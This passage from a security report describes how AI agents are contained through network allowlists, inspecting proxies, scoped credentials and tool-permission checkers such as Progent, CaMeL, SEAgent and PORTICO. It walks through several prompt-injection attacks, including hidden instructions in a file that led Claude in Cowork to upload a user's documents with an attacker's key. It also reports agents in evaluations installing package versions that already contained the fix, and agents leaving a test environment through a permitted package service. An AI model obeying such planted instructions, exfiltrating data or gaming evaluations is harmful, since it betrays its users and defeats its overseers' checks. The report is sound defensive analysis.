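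To check more than the hostname, an operator can use a proxy that terminates TLS, the encryption used by HTTPS. The operator installs the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it, encrypts it again and forwards it. Its rules can then cover the path, the body and the HTTP method, which distinguishes fetching a page from submitting data. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes such a proxy. The proxy applies an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, and denies any request that no rule matches. It returns each refusal immediately, with a reason, so that tools don't hang.

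A proxy that decrypts traffic can read everything in it, including passwords, and somebody has to manage its certificates. Claude Code doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and its experimental option to do so inserts credentials but doesn't filter content. If a company substitutes its own inspecting proxy, Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and local-address check no longer apply to the traffic sent there, so the company's proxy has to provide all of those controls.

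A proxy that inspects requests one at a time can also miss leaked data. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) reports 480 trials in which hidden instructions in web-page previews were meant to make an agent leak data. About 89% succeeded, but the agent used a small model, so that rate is weak evidence about current products. The effect of splitting up the data should depend less on the model. When the agent spread the data over several requests, the measured leakage in any single request fell by 73%, and simple filters for sensitive data missed it. Lan and colleagues found domain allowlists and checks on redirects considerably more effective than defences in the prompt.

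### How files left Cowork through a permitted address

Anthropic had to permit api.anthropic.com in Cowork's proxy because Cowork can't work without calling Claude. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could leave through that permitted hostname, even though the proxy checked it correctly.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a user connected a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies the account making a request to Anthropic. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's account through Anthropic's file service. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

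A legitimate request from Cowork goes to the same host as the upload did, over the same kind of encrypted connection. The two differed in the key, which was inside the encrypted part. Even a proxy that could read the key would have needed to know which key belonged to that session. A rule on paths would have blocked the upload, but it would also have blocked any legitimate use Cowork had for the file service.

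Anthropic's servers couldn't separate the requests either, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other API customer. The company therefore put a proxy inside the virtual machine, where it could tell which requests belonged to the session. The proxy intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that machine. It rejects an attacker's key, and it blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. An injected instruction might still cause an upload, but the file should now go to an account the attacker can't open.

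This fix is easiest for a company that both issues the tokens and controls the proxy. To do the same for an outside code host, a customer would have to know which accounts are its own and build a check for that service. The fix also depends on the virtual machine, because someone who becomes root inside it, as Armadin did, could presumably disable the proxy.

Anthropic lists the case under risks it missed. PromptArmor reports that Johann Rehberger had found the same flaw in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it but did not fix it. If so, Anthropic released Cowork, a product for less technical users, with a flaw it already knew about.

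Anthropic also says that its model-level defences couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual to detect. This is convincing for the phished employee, where the instruction came from the user. It is less convincing here, because a document told the model to send files out with a stranger's key, and injection classifiers exist to catch such instructions. The classifiers might still have failed. PromptArmor ran its main test on Claude Haiku, but it extracted files in a similar test on Opus 4.5, which it considers more resistant.

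### What an allowlist entry grants

Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter. Allowing a domain gives the agent, and therefore anyone who can steer it, access to every function on that domain.

Allowing a familiar domain can give an agent broad access. Docker warns that allowing github.com opens up any content there, including whatever strangers have posted, and that an agent could use such a site to send data out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset list for Codex's cloud service, "Common dependencies", which contains about 70 domains. Among them are github.com, google.com and azure.com, all of which do much more than supply packages.

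Letting an agent reach its model provider's API can also give it access to more than the model. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) present SplitBench, a framework for testing coding agents that may try to cheat. They note that a provider's API may include file storage on a shared account, where one test run could leave material for another. It may also include web search, which runs on the provider's machines and so bypasses the customer's proxy. SplitBench sends model requests through a relay that adds the account's credentials itself and by default forwards only requests for model output.

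Read-only access can also be too permissive. *Avalon-M1* includes coding tasks based on old versions of Go software. The public service that supplies Go packages also offers later versions of that software, so an agent could download the fix it was supposed to write. Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in other evaluations have installed newer versions that already contained the fix.

An operator can narrow an entry by restricting its HTTP methods. OpenAI lets Codex users limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to fetch data or ask what a server supports. This blocks an ordinary upload, but data can still leave in a web address. Houlamy and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a gap between the operations a task needs, such as downloading version 2 of a library, and the controls in their proxy, which can only allow or refuse destinations. Checking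 every request would narrow this gap, but the proxy would have to decrypt the traffic.

### Reaching further through a permitted service

A permitted service has connections of its own, and an agent may be able to use them. This is transitive reach.

A company might run its agents in a sandbox whose allowlist has one entry, an internal cache of public packages. When an agent requests a package the cache doesn't have, the cache downloads it from the internet, stores a copy and passes it on. The agents have no direct internet access, but they can cause internet requests by asking for packages that aren't cached.

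As long as the cache works properly, those requests go only to public registries. But if a flaw lets a client choose any address for the cache to fetch, the agents can reach every website that the cache can reach, even though the allowlist still shows a single internal destination. They may also be able to reach the payroll database if it is on the same network as the cache.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that people who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry but overlook what the service behind it can reach. It draws this lesson from the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents left a test environment through a permitted package service. The lesson applies to any system that runs code behind an allowlist, including build and test servers.

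GitLab's first defence is to block routes that ordinary clients never use. In the example, the agents only need to download packages, so the company can block their access to the cache's administration pages, configuration and system for renewing access tokens. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* adds that administrative pages should require their own login, even for callers inside the network.

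The company should also restrict the cache's own outbound traffic to the registries it serves, with no route to payroll. This restriction probably matters most, because it can still hold after an agent has taken over the cache. SplitBench restricts its own relay and proxy in the same way. Firewall rules outside them block connections to the host machine and private addresses, even if an attacker compromises the relay and proxy.

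A package cache is easier to monitor than most services because its normal traffic varies little. Clients make short connections and small downloads, and most requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for connections that stay open, large outbound transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any call to an administrative route, but these alerts only help if somebody acts on them before the agent has finished.

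GitLab advises companies to treat any internal service that an untrusted workload can reach as if it were exposed to the internet. This standard is hard to meet for internal tools whose owners have relied on the company network to keep strangers out. A company that can't meet it for a service has a good reason to leave that service off the allowlist.

### The cost for agents that browse or install packages

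Strict network rules can have little effect on an agent's performance when the task is well defined. Houlamy and colleagues ran two agents on 180 coding tasks, twice in the original set-up and twice in SplitBench, which gives each task its own list of permitted domains. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 121 and 120 tasks in the original set-up and 118 and 125 in SplitBench. GPT 6.1 Sol passed 142 both times in the original set-up and 140 and 134 in SplitBench. SplitBench also turned off the provider's web search and discarded software installed outside the task's files, so network rules can explain only part of any difference. An agent doing open-ended research has no such list, so these results are weak evidence of how strict rules would affect its performance.

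Blocking all network access works best when someone can prepare the environment beforehand. Codex's cloud service runs its set-up scripts with full internet access, then takes the agent offline by default. OpenAI also removes the environment's secrets after set-up. *Avalon-M1* similarly switches policies and waits until the new policy is in force before the agent's first command. An agent that later needs another library can't download it. Set-up is also a point of exposure, because a malicious package that runs code during installation would have access to both the internet and the secrets.

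Cached access lets an agent read stored copies of web pages without contacting the websites. The agent then can't leak private data in a web address, because the site never receives the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes an optional setting that limits browsing to cached content, so that no live request leaves the network OpenAI controls. OpenAI (2026) says the company applies a similar rule to its staff's use of Codex.

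Lockdown Mode greatly reduces what ChatGPT can do, disabling agent mode and deep research, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports. OpenAI warns that hidden instructions in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort an answer. A package cache similarly gives an agent stored copies of code instead of live downloads, but a cache that fetches missing packages on request still makes live connections for the agent. A cache that an administrator fills in advance is safer but less convenient.

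Case-by-case approval restricts the agent the least. In Claude Code, the user can allow an unfamiliar domain for the session or permanently. OpenAI's policy for its own staff permits expected domains, blocks certain others and requires approval for the rest. But the person approving a domain sees a hostname, which was not enough to reveal the Cowork upload. A user asked to approve api.anthropic.com would almost certainly have agreed.

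Permanent approvals also accumulate. If an administrator has made Claude Code's sandbox compulsory, a user who chooses not to be asked again about a domain allows it in every project. Claude Code's auto mode grants narrower permissions. The agent lists the hosts a command needs, a classifier reviews the list together with the command, and the permission ends when the command does. With GitHub's Copilot coding agent, a firewall blocks a request to a host that isn't allowed, and Copilot adds a warning to the pull request (the proposed code change that a person reviews). The reviewer can then consider the host without holding up a task.

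For most coding work, blocking network access after set-up, except to a short list of destinations, seems the better default. Cached access suits agents that must read the web while holding sensitive data, if the stored pages are good enough for the job. Approval is best kept for rare exceptions, because it adds little protection when the person deciding knows only the destination's name.

### Who must understand an entry before adding it

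The developer who requests a new allowlist entry usually knows why the agent needs the host but may not know what else the host offers. Docker and Anthropic both make the customer responsible for what its network policy allows, so whoever approves the entry has to find out whether a caller can upload data to the host and to which accounts, whether the host will fetch URLs on request, and what other systems it can reach.

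The people who run an internal service are best placed to say what it can do. For an outside service, the approver depends on the vendor's documentation, and the vendor may add functions after the approval. Even a company with all the information can miss the connection between a service's functions and the allowlist, as Anthropic did when it ran the file service and controlled Cowork's allowlist.

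The approver's knowledge helps little if others can add domains to the allowed list without asking. Claude Code merges developers' permitted domains with the company's unless an administrator locks the list. The lock covers only shell commands, and Claude's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules. NVIDIA recommends enforcing the restrictions at every network boundary the agent crosses, using controls the agent can't access.

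Testing can help draw up the list of domains. OpenAI says finding the right ones may take trial and error. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that logs what a policy would block without blocking it. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents under restrictions, checks its proxy and its list of 205 domains before the agent starts. Its probes confirm that forbidden connections and attempts to get around the proxy fail, and that permitted operations still succeed. Such probes are worth running, but Cowork's original proxy could have passed all of them because it enforced its list correctly.

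## Limiting whose authority the agent carries: credentials and identity

An allowlist controls which services an agent can contact, but the agent's credentials determine what it can do there. Credentials are the keys, tokens and passwords that a service checks before it acts on a request. When files left Cowork, they went to an approved address, but the attacker's key directed them to the attacker's account.

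Before acting on a request, a service has to establish who is making it (authentication) and what that party may do (authorization). Many common credentials are poor evidence of identity. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes this point about static API keys and bearer tokens. These work for anyone who presents them, so they show only that the caller has a copy.

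The Demonstrating Proof of Possession standard makes stolen tokens harder to reuse. The program requesting a token creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the issuer ties the token to the public key. The program signs each request with the private key, and the service refuses the token without a valid signature. A thief who finds the token in a log therefore can't use it, but one who can run commands in the agent's environment may be able to take the private key too, or send requests from there.

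### How an agent gets its credentials

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. An agent started on a developer's laptop normally runs under the developer's account, so it can use any saved login the account can read. People shared logins long before agents existed, often because proper delegation was inconvenient. The Decentralized Identity Foundation gives the example of Bob, who can read Alice's file and wants Carol to read it too. Only Alice can change the access list, and if she is away, Bob will probably give Carol his own login.

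A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. A team might create one for its agent and give it enough access to serve all the agent's users. The agent then connects to other systems through the same account, no matter which user made the request.

With a delegated OAuth token, the user logs in to the service directly and approves access, so the application never sees the password. MCP uses OAuth, but SANS, a security training organisation, points out that the protocol doesn't cover how to store the tokens, manage their lifetimes or decide which agents should get them.

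A workload identity belongs to a running program, and the platform that runs the program confirms it. SPIFFE is a framework for such identities. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about the program, such as which machine or container it is in. It then issues a cryptographic identity, so nobody has to copy a password into a settings file. The identity establishes only which program is calling, and an administrator still has to decide what that program may do.

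### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to do something they have no authority to do themselves. Norm Hardy, a programmer, named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, but not the user's.

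An agent that serves many people through one account can become a confused deputy. Suppose a company's document assistant can read every file, and an intern without access to the salary list asks the assistant for it. The file server allows the request because it comes from the assistant's account. The company can prevent this by having the server check the intern's permissions as well.

That check would not have stopped the mailbox assistant, which used its owner's authority to follow instructions in an attacker's email. The server would have allowed the assistant to forward the mail because the owner may forward her own mail. In cases like this, the agent should have less authority than its user.

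### Scope and lifetime

Credential scoping limits a token by resource, action, duration and recipient. A resource limit might name one repository, and an action limit might allow reading but not writing. Duration is how long the token works, and the recipient is the service that should accept it. If several services accept the same token, an attacker can steal it from the least secure one and use it at the others.

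Traditional OAuth scopes are often too coarse to limit an agent's access precisely. For example, a single "write" scope may cover everything the user can change. NIST describes an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, as a response. It lets an application describe the access it wants in detail, such as permission to write to one named repository.

To get a token, the agent or a program acting for it proves its identity and requests access, and the issuer checks the request against a policy. Each time the agent uses the token, the receiving service should check that the token is genuine and current, names that service as the recipient, and covers the action.

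Renewal often relies on a refresh token, a separate credential that the holder exchanges for new access tokens. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, warns in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that a refresh token in the agent's environment is a long-lived secret. An agent with a one-hour access token and a one-year refresh token can renew its access for a year.

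Revocation cancels a token before it expires. If the service checks the token with the issuer at every request, cancellation takes effect at once. Many services instead verify the issuer's signature themselves, which is faster, but they may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Short lifetimes limit that delay and also help when nobody remembers to revoke a token. In the breach of Drift, a sales-chat product from Salesloft, OAuth tokens had stayed active for months after the workflows that needed them ended. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) reports that the breach affected more than 700 organisations.

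Someone also has to decide the scope, which may be impossible until the user gives the agent a task. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example of a browser agent that has to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. It needs to open that page and write in the comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent still has to read but no longer has to write. Checking each tool call makes it easier to control a permission that should lapse partway through a task. A program could work out the new permissions from the conversation so far, but the conversation may now contain a stranger's text, which could influence the result. Clearing the conversation first is safer, but the agent loses whatever it had learned.

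### A bug fix with two tokens

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a rounding error in her company's invoicing code. She could give the agent her personal token, which can read and change 200 repositories for 90 days. Or the company could issue a token for this task that lasts one hour, can read one repository, and can push changes to a new branch but not merge them into the main code.

Twenty minutes after the company or the developer creates the token, the agent installs a malicious package that sends the token to an attacker. The company's token and the developer's token are both bearer tokens, so the attacker can use either one.

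| | Personal token | Task token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories the thief can copy | 200 | 1 |
| What the thief can change | Any of the 200 repositories | New branches in one repository |
| Time left to use it | Almost 90 days | 40 minutes |
| Whose name appears in the logs | The developer's | The agent's |
| What revoking it interrupts | Everything else the developer uses it for | This task |

The one-hour limit does little against a thief who acts immediately, since copying a repository may take less than a minute. In that case, most of the protection comes from limiting the token to one repository. The time limit matters more when an attacker finds the token later, for example by reading a log three weeks after the token was recorded there. By then the task token has expired, while the personal token still has more than two months left.

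The theft may also expose more than the table shows. Developers sometimes leave other keys in their code, and a thief with 200 repositories to search is more likely to find some. Even the task token could give access to more than one repository. If pushing a branch starts an automatic build that has its own credentials, the attacker can push code that reads them.

Narrow tokens can slow the work. If the rounding error turns out to be in a shared library, the agent needs access to another repository, and a person or a rule has to decide whether to grant it. If the fix takes three hours, the agent needs its token renewed. A company that renews the token whenever the agent asks has removed the time limit in practice.

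### What NVIDIA's testers found

NVIDIA published its attack team's findings in July 2026. The agents that the team exploited typically had the same four failures: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outbound connections, and secrets in plain text.

The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Several agents held individual users' credentials but took requests from any authorised user of the company's internal network, which made them confused deputies. The testers could misuse the credentials through the agent and could often collect them and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

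An agent that can run code can also look for secrets. Developers often put credentials in environment variables, which are settings held in a program's memory, to keep them off disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in the container, but an agent with a shell can print every variable with one command. The testers also found tokens, including some OAuth refresh tokens, in code repositories, settings files, command histories and the files where command-line tools save logins.

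The testers often persuaded an agent to cooperate simply by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging it. This is one company's account of the agents it chose to examine, most of them connected to chat, so it is weak evidence of how common each failure is elsewhere. It is better evidence that the failures make one another worse, because a stranger who can talk to an agent that can read its own credentials has enough access to commit a theft.

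### Keeping the secret with a broker

NVIDIA advises developers to keep secrets out of the agent's execution environment and context window. A broker, or credential proxy, does this by adding the credential to a request after it leaves the sandbox. In the bug-fixing example, the agent sends its push without a token. The broker identifies the agent, checks that the push is going to the permitted repository, obtains a short-lived token, attaches it and forwards the request. The agent gets the result but never receives the token, so the malicious package can't steal the token from the agent.

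Thakker recommends combining a broker with short-lived credentials. For services that accept only a permanent API key, he considers a broker the only way to keep the key from the agent.

The agent can still misuse any action that the broker permits. For example, a planted comment in the code might lead it to add a back door to the invoicing software. The broker would confirm that the push came from the right agent and was going to the right repository, then attach the token. It cannot check whether the developer wanted those changes. Thakker describes a broker that adds credentials to any request as "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", and says it needs a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a destination allowlist.

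He also warns that if a broker passes the caller's token on to further services, somebody can steal it at each of them. If all agents share one credential behind the broker, nobody can tell from the logs which agent acted. He adds that storing the secrets on the same machine as the agent moves them without making them safer.

Still, a broker makes an attacker's work considerably harder. Someone who hijacks an agent behind a broker has to act through that agent, within the broker's rules, and loses access when the session ends. A stolen bearer token, by contrast, can be used from any computer until it expires or the issuer revokes it.

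Cowork's local design divides authority in a similar way. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic notes that this token can be revoked independently of the user's credentials, so cutting off a session need not lock the user out. Unlike an agent behind a broker, the virtual machine holds a working credential, which malicious code could try to copy. But the copy would have less authority than the user's login and would be easier to revoke.

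The keychain protects only the secrets stored in it. The SharedRoot attack and Anthropic's phishing exercise both exposed credentials kept in ordinary files. A company that installs a broker for its agents still has to find and remove the credentials its staff have left unprotected.

### Should the agent act as the user?

Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, with the user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two.

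OWASP recommends that systems carry out an agent's actions in the context of the specific user, with the minimum privileges necessary. NVIDIA likewise advises matching the agent's permissions to those of the person invoking it. A company has already decided what each employee may see, and with matched permissions an employee can't use the agent to get around those decisions. Every action also has a responsible person, and when that person leaves, closing their account should cut off the agent as well.

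Separate identities also create work and new risks. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports risks listed by the Kantara Initiative, a digital-identity organisation. They include identities that remain after an agent is retired, dormant credentials that an attacker could use, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains capabilities while its authorization stays the same.

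NIST nevertheless argues for giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates them. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade site, reports similar advice in government guidance. If an agent deletes a database with Alice's login, the log records that Alice did it. This weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action, which NIST considers essential for financial transactions and for sharing health information. Stopping the agent also means disabling Alice's login, and until then the agent can reach everything she can.

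Some agents have no user whose identity they could use. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* distinguishes agents that act for a person from those started by a schedule, an alarm or another agent. South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues (2025) note in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that a single agent may alternate between acting for a user and acting independently.

The two sides differ less than they seem to, because an agent can have its own identity and still be limited by the user's permissions. OWASP's example of acting in the user's context is an OAuth login with minimum scope, which can give the application its own token. Neither OWASP nor NIST recommends giving the agent the user's password.

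Thakker would give every agent its own identity. When an agent works for a particular person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the service allows only actions that both the agent and the person are permitted to take. The logs show both identities.

His example of an agent with no individual user is one that sorts support tickets. It works across every customer's tickets, so it runs under its own identity, and it can read the queue but change only routing and labels. An agent that changes a company's infrastructure usually works for an engineer, so it carries both its own identity and the engineer's. It can propose a change and run the plan, but the change goes through the same review as one written by a person.

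This seems the best default where the company's systems support it. The intern can't get the salary list from the document assistant, because the list is outside *U*, and somebody who hijacks an executive's agent gets only the part of her access that is also in *A*. But the receiving service has to recognise both identities, and one built for ordinary logins may recognise only a single account. This default also doesn't block a harmful action that both the user and the agent are allowed to take. If Alice and her assistant may both email clients, an email to a client prompted by an injected instruction is in *A* ∩ *U*, and the log will contain Alice's name beside an email she never intended. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity-verification company, has a similar concern that an agent may be able to show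 it has authenticated with a valid passkey when nobody has verified what the user wanted.

### NIST's project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, began consulting on agent identity in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM (a standard for creating, updating and removing identities across systems). The initial work would cover agents inside an organisation but not outside agents from untrusted sources. The paper also asked for views on delegation, on revoking agents' keys, and on how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

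The centre received more than 600 responses and has published a summary. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, told a conference that respondents disagreed over whether standards should evolve or change radically, with more favouring evolution. NIST has also widened the project to include consumer uses, which are harder because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the two apart.

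*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October 2026, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they treat each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. NIST holds that stopping a confused deputy requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions together, and that no single principle is enough.

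NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) still described the NCCoE demonstration as planned. A week later, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, listed the status as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI). The centre had yet to publish a draft project description. It intends to finish with a practice guide containing example architectures and build details from its laboratories, so for now companies have NIST's principles but no tested design from the project to copy.

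## Limiting which actions are allowed: tool permissions checked outside the model

If Alice and her assistant are both allowed to email clients, no credential will stop the assistant from sending a client something an attacker wrote. Stopping that email requires checking whether Alice's request needs that particular tool call. Supporters of containment want code outside the model to make this check for every action.

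Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that the tool call is the natural place to check permissions. An agent affects the outside world only through its tools, and a call has a name and typed arguments that ordinary code can compare with a rule. The model's reasoning is free text, which is hard for such code to check.

The check controls only the calls that pass through it, so it needs complete mediation, meaning that no tool call can bypass it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents have no equivalent of an operating system's layers between the user's request and the tools, so a check on tool calls can leave gaps.

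IsolateGPT is a research design that isolates each tool and flags calls outside an agreed plan. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smart-home test in which IsolateGPT handed some intermediate steps to an extra worker without properly checking that worker's permissions. A planted instruction reached the worker, which then opened the front door.

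### One tool call from proposal to log

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The tasks are to summarise her recent emails and post the summary to her account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address.

The model reads the planted instruction and proposes a call to the email tool, with the outside address as recipient and the inbox as the body. The harness first validates the call by checking that the tool exists, that the recipient is text and that no required argument is missing. If an argument were a file path, the harness would also need to resolve it to its true location, because symbolic links can point elsewhere, as they did in the sandbox cases. The malicious call passes validation because the email is well formed.

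The policy decision comes next. The policy for this task permits reading the 20 most recent emails and posting to the user's own Slack account. Any action without a matching rule is forbidden, and no rule permits sending email, so the email tool never runs. The harness returns an error explaining the refusal, and the agent continues. The agent then proposes the Slack post, which matches a rule, so the harness executes it.

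A permission may end between the decision to allow an action and its execution. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, therefore requires either a second check immediately before the action takes effect or a strict ordering of the two events. His system, PORTICO, logs every decision with the task, the requested action, its target and the reason. Refusals are worth logging because a refused email to an unknown recipient may be the only sign that somebody planted an instruction.

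### Why permission to use a shell says so little

A narrow file-writing tool takes a path and some contents. If a rule limits the path to the "reports" folder, the tool can only write files there. The rule's author can work out the worst case by reading the tool's description.

When an agent has a shell tool, the names of its permitted tools show almost nothing about what it can do. The shell tool takes one argument, a command, which may be an entire program. If a policy forbids the email tool but allows the shell, the agent can still send email by running a command.

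Rules that check the text of a command help somewhat. For example, a policy can refuse commands that contain "git push", but the agent could put the same command in a script, and the harness can't monitor what a script does once it starts.

PORTICO tries to translate each command into its effects, such as the files it touches and the servers it contacts, and checks those effects against the policy. If it can't classify a command, it refuses it or asks for explicit approval. This is a sensible default, but Santos-Grueiro audited the translation only on commands that his test agents used, and he doesn't claim that it handles arbitrary shell syntax. Any shell tool therefore still needs operating-system limits.

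### Progent: permissions that grow only with approval

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, or match text against a pattern. Progent applies rules that forbid before rules that allow, and it blocks any call that no rule matches.

Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and the list of tools. Assuming the user is honest, the model has seen nothing an attacker could have written when it drafts the policy. In the to-do example, the first policy permits only a search for the named email, and it must be expanded to permit more actions once the agent has read the list.

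Growth is the dangerous part, because a planted instruction may also ask for new permissions. Progent has a model decide whether an update might be needed without showing it the tool's result. If the answer is yes, the model sees the result and drafts a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, then compares the drafts. Write *A(P)* for the set of calls that policy *P* allows. The new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

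*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

and an expansion if it allows even one call that *P* does not. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, for example, the policy narrows to messages for that account. If a planted email persuades the drafting model to permit sending mail, the solver detects an expansion. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink.

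The guarantee then depends on who approves expansions. Progent can refuse all expansions, accept them all, follow rules for particular tools or ask a person. Refusing them all preserves the guarantee, but in the to-do example it would stop the agent from posting the summary unless a standing rule already allowed the post.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile tool results might loosen its policy during an update. The criticism seems to concern an earlier version of Progent. The solver addresses this risk unless someone has set Progent to accept every expansion of its policy.

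Progent does not protect against an attacker who stays within the policy. Text on a product page might lead a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product over other valid options, and the policy would allow the purchase. Progent also does not examine what the agent writes to the user.

### CaMeL and SEAgent: where the data came from

Progent applies its rules to each call separately, but Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that individually authorised actions can cause harm in combination. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a bank statement and to send an email, but the email may be unsafe if it contains the statement.

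*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and extracts values from it, but can't give instructions to the privileged model. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

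Suppose a user asks CaMeL to email Carol the sales figures from a report. The plan is to open the report, extract the figures and email them to Carol. A sentence planted in the report can't add another email to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the report. The interpreter also tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before sending the email, it checks the call and the tags against a policy, and it can block the email if Carol isn't entitled to see the figures. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) observes that a sandbox that permits outgoing mail can't block an email based on who may read the data in it.

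An agent whose plan is fixed in advance can't carry out some ordinary requests. In the to-do example, the instructions are in the email, and a planner that never reads the email can't know that it calls for a Slack post. Christodorescu and colleagues consider it normal and often desirable for an agent to pick up instructions as it works. Shi and colleagues add that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful.

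Ji and colleagues also found a way to attack CaMeL through the arguments of a planned call. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text with a different ID to that message, so the agent followed the correct plan but gave the attacker access. CaMeL's tags are meant to catch bad arguments, and a policy could refuse any ID taken from a message. But that policy would also have blocked the homeowner's request, because he had told the agent to take the ID from an untrusted message.

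Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, which applies mandatory access control to agents. Under mandatory access control, central rules determine who may do what, and individual programs can't relax them. In SEAgent, each tool carries five labels:

- what it acts on (local data, external data or physical objects)
- whether it reads, writes or executes
- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trustworthy
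- whether its output is private

While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases, and its rules forbid certain patterns in that graph. One rule blocks any sensitive write or execution that results from unfiltered external content, through any number of steps. Another blocks the email tool after the agent has read highly sensitive personal data.

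Such patterns also catch confused-deputy attacks, in which an untrusted agent gets a trusted one to misuse its permissions. In one case study, a web-browsing agent from an unverified source asked a trusted smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent had permission to do so, but SEAgent blocked the request because the path through the graph began with the unverified agent.

The same rules can also block legitimate requests. With the mail reader labelled external and unfiltered, and the Slack tool labelled a moderately sensitive write, SEAgent would block the summary the user asked for. SEAgent also allows any call that matches no rule, the opposite of Progent's default, so a missing rule or a wrong label can let through a call that should have been blocked. Where a rule requires the user's approval, the user can choose to allow the pattern permanently, so the control is not strictly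 mandatory.

### PORTICO: permissions that end with the subtask

A coding agent may need a file for ten minutes but keep access to it for the rest of the day. Santos-Grueiro calls this lingering authority. A short-lived token limits it by expiring after a set time, whereas PORTICO ends the permission when the work that justified it is finished.

PORTICO starts from a contract for the task. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it through to a second. The contract lets the agent edit the first file and run its tests from the start. The agent may request access to the second file, but the contract forbids access to an unrelated file of packaging notes.

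When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, an opaque reference that works only for that file, those operations and that stage of the task. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle. After the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the list of actions it offers the model and rejects any attempt to reuse it. The model may still have the file's name in its context, but it can't access the file with the name alone.

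PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched itself, a change of stage in the workflow software or a person's authenticated decision. The model therefore can't extend its own access by claiming that the work isn't finished, or regain it by announcing a new stage.

### What the tests measured

The evaluations use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so the figures below show what each design did against its own comparison.

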